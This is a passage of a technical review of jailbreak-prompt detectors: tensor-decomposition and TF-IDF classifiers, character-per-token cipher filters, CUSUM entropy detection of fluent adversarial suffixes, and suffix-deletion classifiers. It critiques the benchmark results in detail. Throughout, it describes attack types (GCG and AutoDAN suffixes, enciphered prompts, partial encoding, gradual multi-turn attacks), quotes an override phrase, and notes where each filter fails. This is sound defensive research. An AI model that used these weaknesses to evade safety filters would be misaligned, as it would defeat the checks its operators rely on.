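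Kadali and Papalexakis describe these as the most potent prompts, but they didn't test whether a model obeyed them. Distance from a centroid measures how atypical a prompt is rather than how potent it is. Co-occurrence counts also grow with prompt length, and the paper mentions no correction for this. A very long recipe could therefore rank above a short jailbreak.

### Results on four datasets

The first dataset, Jailbreak Classification, is a public collection on Hugging Face with 666 jailbreaks and 1,324 benign prompts. Jailbreak LLMs has 1,405 jailbreaks and 13,735 other prompts. Kadali and Papalexakis built a third set by merging those 1,405 jailbreaks with benign prompts from the Hugging Face collection. WildJailbreak, the fourth, is much larger, and they sampled from it. (They give the sample size as 4,000 in one place and 2,000 in another, which might mean 2,000 of each kind.)

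They compared CoCoTen with two standard classifiers. A support vector machine (SVM) finds the boundary that separates two classes by the widest margin, and a random forest takes a vote among many decision trees. Both used word counts weighted by a formula explained below. The table gives F1 scores when 20% of the prompts are labeled and when 0.5% are. The last column shows results from a single run of BERT, a neural network pretrained on large amounts of text.

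| Dataset | CoCoTen, 20% | SVM, 20% | Random forest, 20% | CoCoTen, 0.5% | SVM, 0.5% | Random forest, 0.5% | BERT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Jailbreak Classification | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| Jailbreak LLMs | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Merged set | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.76 |

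CoCoTen's best result is on the merged set, where it scores 0.83 with 0.5% of the labels (about 13 prompts), nearly twice the random forest's 0.42. With 20% of the labels, CoCoTen has no clear advantage on any dataset, and it trails both simpler classifiers by 0.10 on Jailbreak LLMs and 0.06 on WildJailbreak.

The comparison at 0.5% exaggerates CoCoTen's lead because the other classifiers barely worked. If two classes are the same size and a classifier gives every prompt the same label, its F1 is 0.67 for one class and 0 for the other, or 0.33 on average. The SVM scored between 0.32 and 0.34 on all four datasets, so it almost certainly gave every prompt the same label. (The paper doesn't say that it averages F1 over the classes, but the scores are consistent with that.) Random guessing would have scored about 0.50.

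The simpler classifiers improved quickly as labels were added. With 2% of the merged set labelled, about 54 prompts, the SVM matched CoCoTen at 0.86. On Jailbreak LLMs and WildJailbreak, both simpler classifiers had matched or beaten CoCoTen by then. CoCoTen's advantage therefore matters mainly to someone who has a few dozen labels and can't easily get another hundred. Its results with so few labels also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.19 on Jailbreak LLMs.

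CoCoTen had another advantage over classifiers trained only on the labelled prompts, because its decomposition also used the unlabelled ones. Applying the same nearest-neighbour rule to compressed, weighted word counts from the whole collection would have shown whether co-occurrences helped or only the unlabelled data did, but the paper doesn't include that test.

CoCoTen took 18 to 48 seconds per dataset to run at all the label percentages. The random forest took 58 to 112 seconds, the SVM 98 to 2,826, and one pass of BERT 975 to 1,598. A linear SVM can normally learn from a few thousand short texts in seconds, so the long SVM times probably reflect the choice of settings. These times are for processing a whole collection, so they give little indication of how long a user would wait for one new prompt to be checked.

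### Two explanations for the weak scores

Kadali and Papalexakis attribute the weaker scores to the data. They point to redundant prompts in Jailbreak LLMs and suggest that the machine-written prompts in WildJailbreak may be less effective attacks. They note that BERT also did badly on both datasets.

However, Jailbreak LLMs and the merged set contain the same 1,405 jailbreaks and differ only in their benign prompts. With 20% of the labels, changing the benign prompts raised CoCoTen's F1 from 0.69 to 0.89 and BERT's from 0.65 to 0.94. Flaws in the jailbreaks can't explain a difference that large. Redundancy would also tend to raise scores, because a test prompt is easy to label if a near copy of it is already labeled.

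A more likely explanation is that both halves of Jailbreak LLMs come from one repository and resemble each other, while the merged set takes its jailbreaks from one source and its benign prompts from another. A classifier can do well on the merged set by learning to recognise the source. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) found that collections of ordinary prompts have quite distinct vocabularies. For example, "email" is typical of a business collection, "act" of a collection of role prompts, and "output" of Self-Instruct, a set of instructions with responses.

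*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results on nearly the same data, Jailbreak LLMs plus 78 more jailbreaks. Its BERT classifier reached 98.4% accuracy, and a method similar to a random forest reached 96.5% from weighted word counts. These scores may be too high, because the researchers added reworded copies of prompts to their data and don't say whether they did so before separating the training and test sets. If they did, versions of the same prompt could be in both. Even so, the data alone probably doesn't explain BERT's 0.65 in the CoCoTen experiments.

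### From a collection to an incoming prompt

CoCoTen as tested sorts a collection that is already complete. The vocabulary and the patterns come from all the prompts, including those it has to label. A filter would have to handle a prompt that arrives later, and the obvious way is to keep the patterns and find the ten numbers $c_r$ that best reproduce the new matrix $Y$:

$$\min_{c_1,\dots,c_R}\ \sum_{i,j}\Bigl(Y_{ij}-\sum_{r=1}^{R}a_{ir}\,b_{jr}\,c_r\Bigr)^2$$

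This is a small least-squares problem that a computer can solve quickly, but the experiments don't show how accurate the labels would be. Kadali and Papalexakis leave real-time use for future work.

Words that weren't in the collection are also a problem. They have no row or column, so the method must ignore them or repeat the decomposition. An optimised suffix made of unfamiliar fragments could therefore be missing from the matrix. A filter that compares word pairs with a large outside baseline of ordinary text would treat the same fragments as evidence of an attack. CoCoTen has no such baseline, so it can learn that a pair is more common in its jailbreaks than in its benign prompts, but not whether the pair is unusual in English.

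The paper bases its claim of robustness against new strategies on the detector's design and reports no test against an attacker who knew about the detector. Two related studies, *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?* (2025) and *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026), apply tensor decomposition to a language model's internal layers instead of the words of the prompt.

### Classifiers that use weighted word counts

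The simpler classifiers in these comparisons use term frequency–inverse document frequency (TF-IDF), which gives a word more weight if it appears in few prompts. In its basic form, the weight of a word or word pair $t$ in prompt $d$ is

$$w(t,d)=f(t,d)\,\log\frac{M}{m(t)}$$

where $f(t,d)$ is its count in the prompt, $M$ is the number of prompts in the training data, and $m(t)$ is the number that contain it. In a collection of 1,000 prompts, a single "the" has a weight of 0.11 if 900 of them contain the word. A single "disregard" has a weight of 4.6 if only ten do. A linear classifier multiplies each weight by a coefficient learned from the labels and adds up the results, so a reader can see exactly which words led to a decision.

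Rao, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline*, trained an SVM on more than 28,000 prompts weighted in this way. They first removed common words such as "the" and anything that wasn't alphabetic, including punctuation. This removes most of what makes a gibberish suffix look strange, so the classifier has to rely on recognisable words.

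The classifier was 93.4% accurate on the held-out prompts. It blocked 96.5% of the attacks and 13% of the benign prompts. Under the paper's definitions, in which "benign" is the positive class, the 96.5% is the share of attacks blocked, but the paper presents it as evidence that few benign prompts are blocked.

The SVM was one stage in a larger system that also compared prompts with a database of known attacks and ran them through two neural classifiers. The combined system blocked 1,405 of 1,456 attacks, the same 96.5% as the SVM alone, so the other stages apparently added nothing. None of the 51 attacks that got through succeeded, but this is weak evidence for the filter because the target model resisted most attacks anyway. When a weaker set of filters let 719 attacks through, 15 succeeded. At that rate, about one of the 51 would succeed on average, so it isn't surprising that none did.

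Classifiers based on word counts have done less well on new data. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained a TF-IDF classifier and DeBERTa, a neural network related to BERT, on 694 prompts and tested both on material from other sources. They report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes.

| Test prompts | TF-IDF AUROC | TF-IDF detection rate at 1% false positives | TF-IDF macro-F1 | DeBERTa macro-F1 |
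|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Same sources as the training data | 0.90 | 28% | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 0.67 | 11% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Prompt injections and benign prompts with suspicious words | 0.92 | 23% | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| A larger set of prompt injections | 0.74 | 4% | 0.67 | 0.64 |

The TF-IDF classifier had the best macro-F1 of any model on the third set, even though that set's benign prompts were chosen to contain suspicious words. Akinrele and Gowda attribute this to regularities in that dataset. The other rows support their explanation, because the classifier had a lower macro-F1 even on prompts from its own training sources.

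They also tried adding features for explicit attack phrases, such as instructions to disregard rules. On the third set, this lowered the macro-F1 from 0.81 to 0.62 and the detection rate at 1% false positives from 23% to about 1%. The benign prompts in that set contained the same phrases, so the added features mostly raised the scores of benign prompts.

### Attack structure or familiar templates?

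A classifier might learn what makes a jailbreak work, such as an attempt to replace the model's instructions or give the model a persona without rules. Or it might learn only the wording of the jailbreaks already collected. Either classifier would do well on a random test split, because public jailbreaks often share a template.

Hawkins and colleagues tried to separate the two by withholding one type of jailbreak at a time from training. BERT still detected between 92% and 100% of the withheld type, and did worst on ethical appeals, which argue that breaking the rules is the moral choice. This suggests that it learned something more general than individual templates. But most of the type labels came from a model that was just over 80% accurate, so the training data probably still included some jailbreaks of the withheld type. Different types also share vocabulary. The researchers found that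 jailbreaks often mention OpenAI and ethics, and a classifier could recognise a new type from those words alone. They didn't run the withholding test with word counts.

Withholding an entire dataset from training is a stricter test, because the classifier can't learn the habits of the people who compiled it. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, did this with 18 datasets, using classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations. For one model, AUROC fell from 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation to 0.912. Another classifier identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time, and many of the datasets contained only attacks or only benign prompts, so the source often revealed the label. Fomin didn't test word counts, but a classifier based on them could use the same shortcut, since vocabulary differs greatly between datasets. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports AUROCs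 of 0.90 to 0.98 for TF-IDF on toxicity and jailbreak data, and attributes them to distinctive vocabulary.

The clearest evidence of what such a classifier learns comes from *PIDS-Bench*, in which Shire and Kim (2026) inspected the coefficients of a TF-IDF classifier trained to detect prompt injections. Apart from very common words, the strongest signs of an attack included "disregard", "guidelines", "instructions", "hidden" and "system". The classifier had an F1 of 0.966 on held-out prompts from the same sources as its training data, but it flagged 46% of 872 benign prompts on security, instructions and related subjects, drawn from public collections.

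Among the prompts that the classifier considered probably malicious, one asked why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky, and another asked for help writing a system prompt that would resist attacks. Both contain words typical of an injection, and the classifier can't represent the difference between quoting an instruction and giving one. It also flagged about 25% of benign legal texts, but no medical ones.

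Word pairs add some information about structure, since "disregard your" is closer to a command than "disregard" alone, but they don't solve the problem. This classifier already used adjacent pairs, and CoCoTen's wider window would place "disregard" near "prompt" in both an attack and a question about one. Neural networks may rely on similar shortcuts, since DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, flagged 46% of the same benign prompts and DeBERTa flagged 31%.

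Shire and Kim tried to correct this by adding 419 benign prompts with security-related language to the training data. On benign test prompts written in a similar way, DeBERTa's false positive rate fell from 48% to 0.1%. On benign prompts from public collections, it fell only from 31.4% to 31.0%, and changing the number of added prompts made no consistent difference. DeBERTa had apparently learned to recognise the added prompts' style, and still flagged harmless security questions that real users had phrased differently.

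## Detecting enciphered text and fluent suffixes

A single perplexity score for the whole prompt is unreliable for detecting two kinds of attack. Enciphered text looks strange to a person, but its perplexity can overlap with that of ordinary prompts. Fluent suffixes come from an optimiser designed to keep perplexity low. Researchers have proposed a separate detector for each, and unlike the classifiers above, neither learns the wording of known attacks. The detector for enciphered text counts characters and tokens, while the one for fluent suffixes adds up a quantity that the model can compute as it processes the prompt.

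### Ciphers and byte-pair tokenisers

Many language models use a tokeniser built by byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes. For English text, these are letters, digits, spaces and punctuation marks. The procedure finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a large body of text, merges them into a new symbol, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. In English it might merge "t" and "h", and later "th" and "e", so that "the" becomes one token. The finished vocabulary is in effect a record of which characters commonly occur together.

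A Caesar cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of three, "the" becomes "wkh", which is so rare in ordinary text that the procedure is unlikely to have merged its letters. The tokeniser therefore builds the enciphered word from shorter pieces.

Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, use this as a filter. They compute the average number of characters per token (CPT),

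$$\mathrm{CPT}=\frac{\text{characters in the prompt}}{\text{tokens in the prompt}}$$

and flag the prompt if the result is too low. Their example is a passage from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech, which they split with GPT-4o's tokeniser before and after applying the cipher.

| Version | Characters | Tokens | Characters per token |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain English | 613 | 128 | 4.8 |
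| Caesar cipher, shift of three | 613 | 294 | 2.1 |

The threshold for this tokeniser is 2.92, so the filter passes the first version and flags the second. The filter doesn't require identifying the cipher, and it adds almost no computation because the model's software has to tokenise the prompt anyway.

Perplexity is a weaker signal here because it is an average per token, and a cipher spreads the message over more tokens. Suppose a 20-token sentence has a perplexity of 50, which is a total surprise of about 78. A reversible cipher adds no information, so the total would still be 78 for a model that could decode it perfectly. If the enciphered sentence takes 46 tokens, its perplexity would be only 5.5. Real models decode ciphers imperfectly, so their perplexities are higher, but the extra tokens still lower the average. Zychlinski and Kainan tested three small models, with 270 million to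 1.7 billion parameters, and found that perplexity alone did not clearly separate ordinary prompts from encoded ones, but perplexity and CPT together did.

The filter probably doesn't help much against GCG suffixes, which the paper doesn't test. GCG picks tokens from the whole vocabulary, and most tokens in a 200,000-token vocabulary are several characters long.

### Error rates on encoded prompts

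Zychlinski and Kainan collected 19,816 English prompts from seven public datasets and encoded each in five ways: a Caesar cipher, Base64, binary digits, reversed text, and leetspeak, which replaces some letters with similar-looking digits. They chose one threshold per tokeniser, using all the encodings together, then measured how accurately it separated ordinary prompts from each kind of encoded prompt.

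| Tokeniser | Threshold | Accuracy, reversed text | Accuracy, each other encoding | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.4% | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.4% | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.1% | 99.4% | 1.2% |

The paper gives no false positive rates, but the accuracies imply the approximate values in the last column. Each tokeniser has the same accuracy on four quite different encodings, probably because nearly all of its errors were on the ordinary prompts, which are the same in every comparison. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, an error rate of 0.4% on 39,632 prompts is about 159 errors, or 0.8% of the ordinary prompts. Reversed text adds roughly 80 errors, presumably reversed prompts that the filter missed. Reversed text still contains the original letters and some common letter pairs.

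No separate test set is mentioned, but this matters less than usual because a single threshold fitted to about 119,000 prompts has little room to overfit. The choice of ordinary prompts is a bigger concern, because more than a third come from one collection about Science On a Sphere, a museum display, and another large group is about the video game Dota 2. A developer's prompt containing an encryption key or a long row of numbers would also break into short tokens, and these results don't show how often the filter would flag such prompts.

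### Short prompts and partly encoded ones

Zychlinski and Kainan report that the method works on texts as short as about three tokens. It may well detect encoded text of that length, but it can also flag ordinary short messages. "Ok" has two characters, so its CPT can't exceed 2, and every threshold in the table would flag it. "2+2=?" has five characters, so its CPT is at most 2.5 if the tokeniser splits it into two or more tokens.

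Longer words don't fully solve this, because an average over a few tokens varies a lot. Suppose tokens in ordinary English average 4.5 characters with a standard deviation of 2.5, and their lengths vary independently. With a threshold of 2.92 characters, the filter would wrongly flag roughly 14% of three-token messages, 2% of ten-token messages and 0.03% of thirty-token messages. An operator could exempt very short messages, which have little room for an encoded request.

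An attacker may also encode only part of a prompt. The plain text around it then raises the average, much as a normal request can hide a short suffix from a perplexity filter. The paper proposes the same remedy, a sliding window, and sets its length at five tokens. It gives one example, a prompt containing some Base64, but no error rates. Under the assumptions above, about 8% of ordinary five-token windows would fall below 2.92, and a prompt with 20 separate windows would have an 81% chance of containing at least one such window. A windowed version would therefore need to use a much lower threshold or require several low windows in a row.

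### Languages other than English

The filter measures how well the tokeniser's vocabulary fits the text, and for many languages the fit is poor. Zychlinski and Kainan found that CPT was much worse at telling encoded prompts from ordinary Chinese and Arabic. In Chinese this is partly unavoidable because many words have only one or two characters. Even a tokeniser that gave every two-character word its own token would have a CPT of only 2.

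They solve this by first checking the script with a second tokeniser, GPT-2's, which handles little besides Latin letters well. It often splits a Chinese character into several tokens, each holding only some of the character's bytes. Each token produces at least one symbol when decoded separately, so the decoded pieces are longer in total than the original text. For example, the three characters of "你好吗" ("how are you?") become six tokens, which decode to at least six symbols. For English, encoded or not, the two lengths are equal. The filter can use this difference to recognise Chinese or Arabic and avoid applying the English threshold to it. The paper does not cover enciphered Chinese and Arabic, because there is little evidence about how well such attacks work.

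The problem extends to many other languages, and its size depends on the tokeniser. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) compares token counts for the same sentences in English and Indian languages. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, Hindi needs 1.57 times as many tokens as English, and Marathi 1.82 times. With the older GPT-4 tokeniser, the ratios are 4.78 and 5.04, about twice the 2.3 that the Caesar cipher produced in the speech. If English averages 4.5 characters per token and the translations are about as long as the originals, Hindi would have a CPT of about 2.9 with the newer tokeniser, almost exactly at the threshold, and Marathi about 2.5. Hinglish, which mixes Hindi and English, has a ratio of 1.28 and would usually pass.

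Checking the script doesn't cover every case. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) found that every non-English language it tested needed more tokens than English. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, Yoruba had the highest ratio, even though it is written in Latin letters. Yoruba mixes plain letters with accented and dotted ones, so it is hard to predict how GPT-2's tokeniser would classify it.

Even for English, the threshold doesn't carry over between tokenisers. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, found that English averages about 4.2 to 4.8 characters per token with most tokenisers, but only 3.1 with the one used by Claude 4.7 and 4.8, so a threshold of 2.9 would leave almost no margin with that tokeniser. It also found that Khmer needs about 13 times as many tokens as English with the tokenisers of Mistral and NVIDIA, while no script needs more than 3.4 times as many with Google's.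 An operator can avoid some of this variation by always running the filter with the same public tokeniser, whichever model answers the prompt, and by setting a threshold for each language its users write in.

### Entropy as a signal of fluent suffixes

A fluent suffix consists mostly of normal words, so its tokens have normal lengths. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues present a detector called CPD Online. Instead of checking token lengths, it uses changepoint detection to look for a point in the prompt where the model's next-token predictions become less certain and stay that way.

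The signal is the entropy of the model's prediction at each position $t$:

$$H_t=-\sum_{v}P(v\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\log P(v\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $v$ runs over every token in the vocabulary. Entropy is low when the model strongly expects one particular token and high when many are plausible. It differs from the surprise used in perplexity because it doesn't depend on which token actually follows. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 99% and divides the other 1% equally among 100 tokens. The entropy is 0.10. If one of those 100 tokens appears, its surprise is 9.2, but the entropy at that position is still 0.10.

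Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest, as the intuition behind their method, that an optimiser that has to keep its text fluent can do more at high-entropy positions, where it has more plausible tokens to choose from. They observed that plain requests, harmful or harmless, have entropies similar to those of the system prompt (the developer's fixed instructions that precede each user's message). Optimised suffixes often raise the entropy for many tokens in a row.

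CPD Online therefore uses the system prompt as its baseline. It takes the median entropy $\hat\mu$ of the system prompt's tokens and estimates their spread as

$$\hat\sigma=1.4826\times\mathrm{median}\,|H_i-\hat\mu|$$

The constant makes $\hat\sigma$ equal to the standard deviation when the values follow a bell curve. Each token of the user's message then gets a standardised entropy:

$$Z_t=\frac{H_t-\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma}$$

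Medians keep a few extreme tokens from distorting the baseline. If a short system prompt had entropies of 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 6.0, the median would be 2.0 and $\hat\sigma$ would be 0.74. The mean and standard deviation would be 2.6 and 2.0, mostly because of the last token. A user token with an entropy of 3.0 would get a $Z$ of 1.35 with the medians but only 0.2 with the mean and standard deviation.

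### Adding up the evidence with CUSUM

The standardised entropies of a fluent suffix may be only slightly high, so CPD Online adds them up. It uses the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for monitoring industrial quality. The running total starts at $W_0=0$ and changes with every token:

$$W_t=\max(0,\;W_{t-1}+Z_t-k)$$

The detector subtracts the slack, $k$, at each step so that small fluctuations don't build up. The total, $W_t$, can't go below zero, so a long, predictable opening can't offset a later rise. The detector raises an alarm when $W_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. It estimates that the suffix starts at the token after the last one where the total was zero.

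The table follows five tokens with a threshold of 3 and three values of the slack.

| Token | $Z_t$ | $W_t$, slack 0 | $W_t$, slack 0.5 | $W_t$, slack −0.5 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 1.6 | |

With a slack of 0, the alarm comes at token 5, when the total reaches 3.1. The total was last zero at token 2, so the estimated start of the suffix is token 3. No single token stands out, as the highest value is 1.2. A slack of 0.5 gives no alarm. A slack of −0.5 gives an alarm one token earlier, but the total never returns to zero, so the estimated start moves back to token 1.

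The prompt's overall score is the highest total it reaches. This equals the largest sum over any unbroken stretch of tokens,

$$\max_t W_t=\max_{i\le j}\sum_{t=i}^{j}(Z_t-k)$$

or zero if every such sum is negative. Unlike windowed perplexity, CUSUM doesn't require anyone to fix the length of the stretch in advance. A small shift of 0.3 per token that lasts 40 tokens adds 12 to the total, more than a single token with a $Z$ of 5.

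Sums also have a drawback, which is that they tend to grow with the length of the prompt. Suppose the standardised entropies of an ordinary prompt are independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With a slack of 0, the prompt's highest total would average about 12 for 100 tokens and about 24 for 400. If the mean were 0.1 instead, the highest total for 400 tokens would average about 48. CPD Online's score has no correction for length, so a threshold chosen on short questions could flag many long documents.

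### The matched benchmark

To test the method, Alshaalan and Rodrigues appended optimised suffixes to harmful requests. The 1,012 adversarial prompts came from five methods: 200 from GCG, 200 from AutoDAN, 200 from AutoDAN-HGA (which recombines promising prompts with a genetic algorithm), 312 from AdvPrompter (which trains a small language model to write suffixes), and 100 from BEAST (which uses beam search). Another 1,012 prompts were benign, half from TyDiQA (questions in many languages) and half from OpenOrca (instructions).

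They sampled the benign prompts so that their perplexities had the same distribution as those of the AutoDAN, AdvPrompter and BEAST attacks. As a result, whole-prompt perplexity had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51 on the six models, no better than guessing. This result doesn't show how well perplexity would do on normal traffic, but the sampling makes the benchmark a good test of whether a detector uses anything beyond average perplexity.

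For each model, the table compares CPD Online (with a slack of 0) to the best of five windowed perplexity filters. The thresholds are those that gave the highest F1 on four fifths of the data, and the scores are averages over the held-out fifths.

| Model | Best window | F1, windowed | F1, CPD Online | AUROC, windowed | AUROC, CPD Online |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 15 tokens | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
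| LLaMA-2-13B | 10 tokens | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 1 token | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 10 tokens | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 token | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10 tokens | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

CPD Online is clearly better on the LLaMA models and about equal on Vicuna-7B, where its F1 is only 0.001 higher and its AUROC is lower. The results also varied considerably between fifths. On Vicuna-13B, CPD Online's F1 is 0.03 higher, but the standard deviation of that F1 is 0.11.

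These F1 scores are less impressive than they look, because half of the prompts are attacks and a filter that flagged everything would score 0.67. With its score of 0.82 on LLaMA-2-7B, CPD Online caught roughly 84% of the attacks and wrongly flagged about 22% of the benign prompts. The windowed filter, with 0.74, caught about 83% of the attacks and wrongly flagged about 42% of the benign prompts. These rates are estimates from F1 and the share of flagged prompts that were benign. CPD Online therefore roughly halved the false alarms on a deliberately difficult set of benign prompts, but 22% would still be far too many for a filter that refuses whatever it flags.

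The researchers resampled the benign prompts to have perplexities up to three times those of the attacks, then chose new thresholds. CPD Online's average F1 over the six models barely changed, going from 0.814 to 0.822, while the best windowed filter's fell from 0.773 to 0.744. These results are consistent with unusual but harmless text raising perplexity throughout a prompt without causing a lasting rise in entropy partway through.

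### Where the alarms occur

On LLaMA-2-7B, 79.6% of the prompts that CPD Online flagged were attacks with alarms only inside the suffix, and the other 20.4% were benign prompts, which have no suffix. No attack had an alarm before its suffix began. With 15-token windows, only 38.7% of the flagged prompts were attacks with alarms only inside the suffix. Another 27.6% were attacks with an alarm in a window that started before the suffix and ended inside it, and 33.7% were benign.

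Part of this difference comes from how the two methods report an alarm. A fixed window that covers one token of the request and 14 of the suffix counts as straddling the boundary, even though it points to nearly the right place. CUSUM reports a single token only after enough evidence has accumulated, so its alarm tends to fall well inside the suffix. The percentages also describe where the alarm occurs, not how close the estimated starting token is to the true one. The estimated start matters more to an operator who wants to delete the suffix.

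### Accumulated loss works better than entropy

CPD Online differs from windowed perplexity in two ways. It uses entropy instead of token loss (the surprise of the token that actually appears), and it uses a running sum instead of a window. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested all four combinations of these choices on LLaMA-2-7B, with one-token windows.

| Method | F1, token loss | F1, entropy | AUROC, token loss | AUROC, entropy |
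|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Running sum (CUSUM) | 0.874 | 0.818 | 0.918 | 0.878 |
| One-token window | 0.734 | 0.699 | 0.783 | 0.706 |

The improvement comes from the running sum. Token loss outperforms entropy with either method, so the paper's most accurate detector is accumulated token loss, which is closely related to perplexity. This somewhat changes the lesson of the 2023 filters, because fluent suffixes evidently do leave a trace in the token probabilities, at least on this model, but averaging over a whole prompt or a fixed window loses much of it.

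The researchers used entropy for their main results because it lets them use the system prompt as a baseline, which they say token loss does not. They don't explain why, but a model may have seen common system prompts so often in training that its loss on them is unusually low, making them a poor baseline for users' messages. An operator with a sample of ordinary prompts could use those as the baseline instead, and accumulated token loss would then be worth trying first.

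### How far the results extend

How CPD Online compares with the windowed filter depends on the slack. A slack of −0.5 raised CPD Online's F1 on every model, to between 0.81 and 0.86, but Alshaalan and Rodrigues report this setting only as a variant because the standard method doesn't allow negative slack. A slack of 0.5 lowered F1 to 0.71 and 0.70 on the two Vicuna models, below the windowed filter's 0.77.

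CPD Online also lost its lead on unfamiliar attacks when the slack was 0. In this test, the researchers chose the threshold without one type of attack and then measured how well the detector caught that type. CPD Online's average F1 was between 0.45 and 0.49, against 0.47 to 0.51 for the best windowed filter. Much of the fall from 0.8 comes from the mix of prompts, since one type of attack supplies at most 312 prompts against about 1,000 benign ones. A detector that still caught 84% of 200 attacks and flagged 22% of 1,012 benign prompts would have an F1 of only about 0.57. The mix doesn't explain the lost lead, because it was the same for both detectors. With a slack of −0.5, CPD Online was ahead again by 0.02 to 0.03.

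The six models have between 7 and 14 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so the results may not apply to the much larger models that companies now run. All six received the same attack prompts, so some of the suffixes were probably optimised for a different model and might not have worked on the one whose entropies the detector measured. A suffix that does work could be easier or harder to detect.

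The detector also needs the model's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. A company has these for its own model, but a customer doesn't if the interface returns only text. The tests cover optimised suffixes at the end of a user's message, but not attacks placed at the start or hidden in retrieved documents. Some of the GCG suffixes were designed to fool LLaMA Guard, a safety classifier, but none were designed to fool CPD Online. Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge that an attacker might look for suffixes that shift entropy less, but they don't measure how much harder this would make the attack.

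The false positive rate in other languages is also an open question. A smaller supplementary experiment left out Swahili and Finnish because the tokeniser handled them so badly, and the researchers recommend checking the rate for each language before using the detector. An operator with an English system prompt and Swahili-speaking users would need that check.

The same running sum can cover a whole conversation. *SafeDream* (2026) gives each turn a risk score, converts it to log-odds, subtracts the average for benign conversations and adds the remainder to the sum. This is meant to catch attackers who approach a forbidden request gradually, so that no single message looks very suspicious.

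### Deleting suffixes with a trained classifier

Khachaturov and Mullins (2025), in *Adversarial Suffix Filtering*, instead train a model to recognise suffixes. Their system first splits the prompt into sentence-like segments without relying on punctuation. A small BERT classifier labels each segment as normal or adversarial. If a segment labelled adversarial lies between two normal ones, the system treats the label as a mistake and reverses it. It then deletes the remaining adversarial segments, or raises a warning if the operator prefers.

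The training data combined 52,000 ordinary instructions with 419,429 suffixes from GCG and two versions of AmpleGCG, a language model trained to write similar suffixes. On held-out data of the same kind, the classifier achieved an F1 of 98.4% on individual segments. This isn't comparable with CPD Online's 0.82, which was measured on whole prompts, including attacks written to be fluent. The test suffixes for the full system also came from AmpleGCG, so the experiments don't show how it would handle AutoDAN or AdvPrompter.

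The table shows how often an attack succeeded with and without the filter. An attack counts as successful if any of 20 suffixes gets a harmful answer.

| Model and attack | No filter | With filter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-7B, AmpleGCG | 81.1% | 1.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, newer AmpleGCG | 93.1% | 4.0% |
| GPT-3.5, AmpleGCG | 92.1% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4, newer AmpleGCG | 18.4% | 3.9% |

The reduction to below 4% claimed in the paper's abstract doesn't fit the GPT-3.5 result. In one failure on GPT-3.5, the system deleted most of the suffix but left two ordinary words, which were enough to make the model comply. The system removed 76.4% of suffixes completely and returned an empty prompt in 2.9% of cases, so about a fifth of the suffixes apparently survived in part. On 50 prompts, it also cut the success rates against GPT-3.5 of two techniques designed to get suffixes past perplexity filters, from 80%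 to 18% and from 78% to 16%.

Khachaturov and Mullins measured how the filter affects ordinary users by running standard tests with it on, but they give no false positive rate for prompts. Most scores changed by 1.5% or less, but HellaSwag fell by 3.0% and 3.4% on the two models tested, and WinoGrande by 3.9% and 5.1%. They consider most of the changes noise. The consistent drops on those two tests look more like a real effect. Perhaps the classifier mistakes the incomplete sentences in both tests for part of a suffix.

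## Choosing a threshold and running the filter in practice

Many of the tests above used equal numbers of adversarial and ordinary prompts. Attacks are far rarer on a public service, so most alarms can be false even when the filter's error rates look low. This affects where an operator should set the threshold and what the system should do with a flagged prompt.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

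If a share $\pi$ of all prompts is adversarial, a filter with detection rate $R$ and false positive rate $F$ has a precision of

$$P=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}$$

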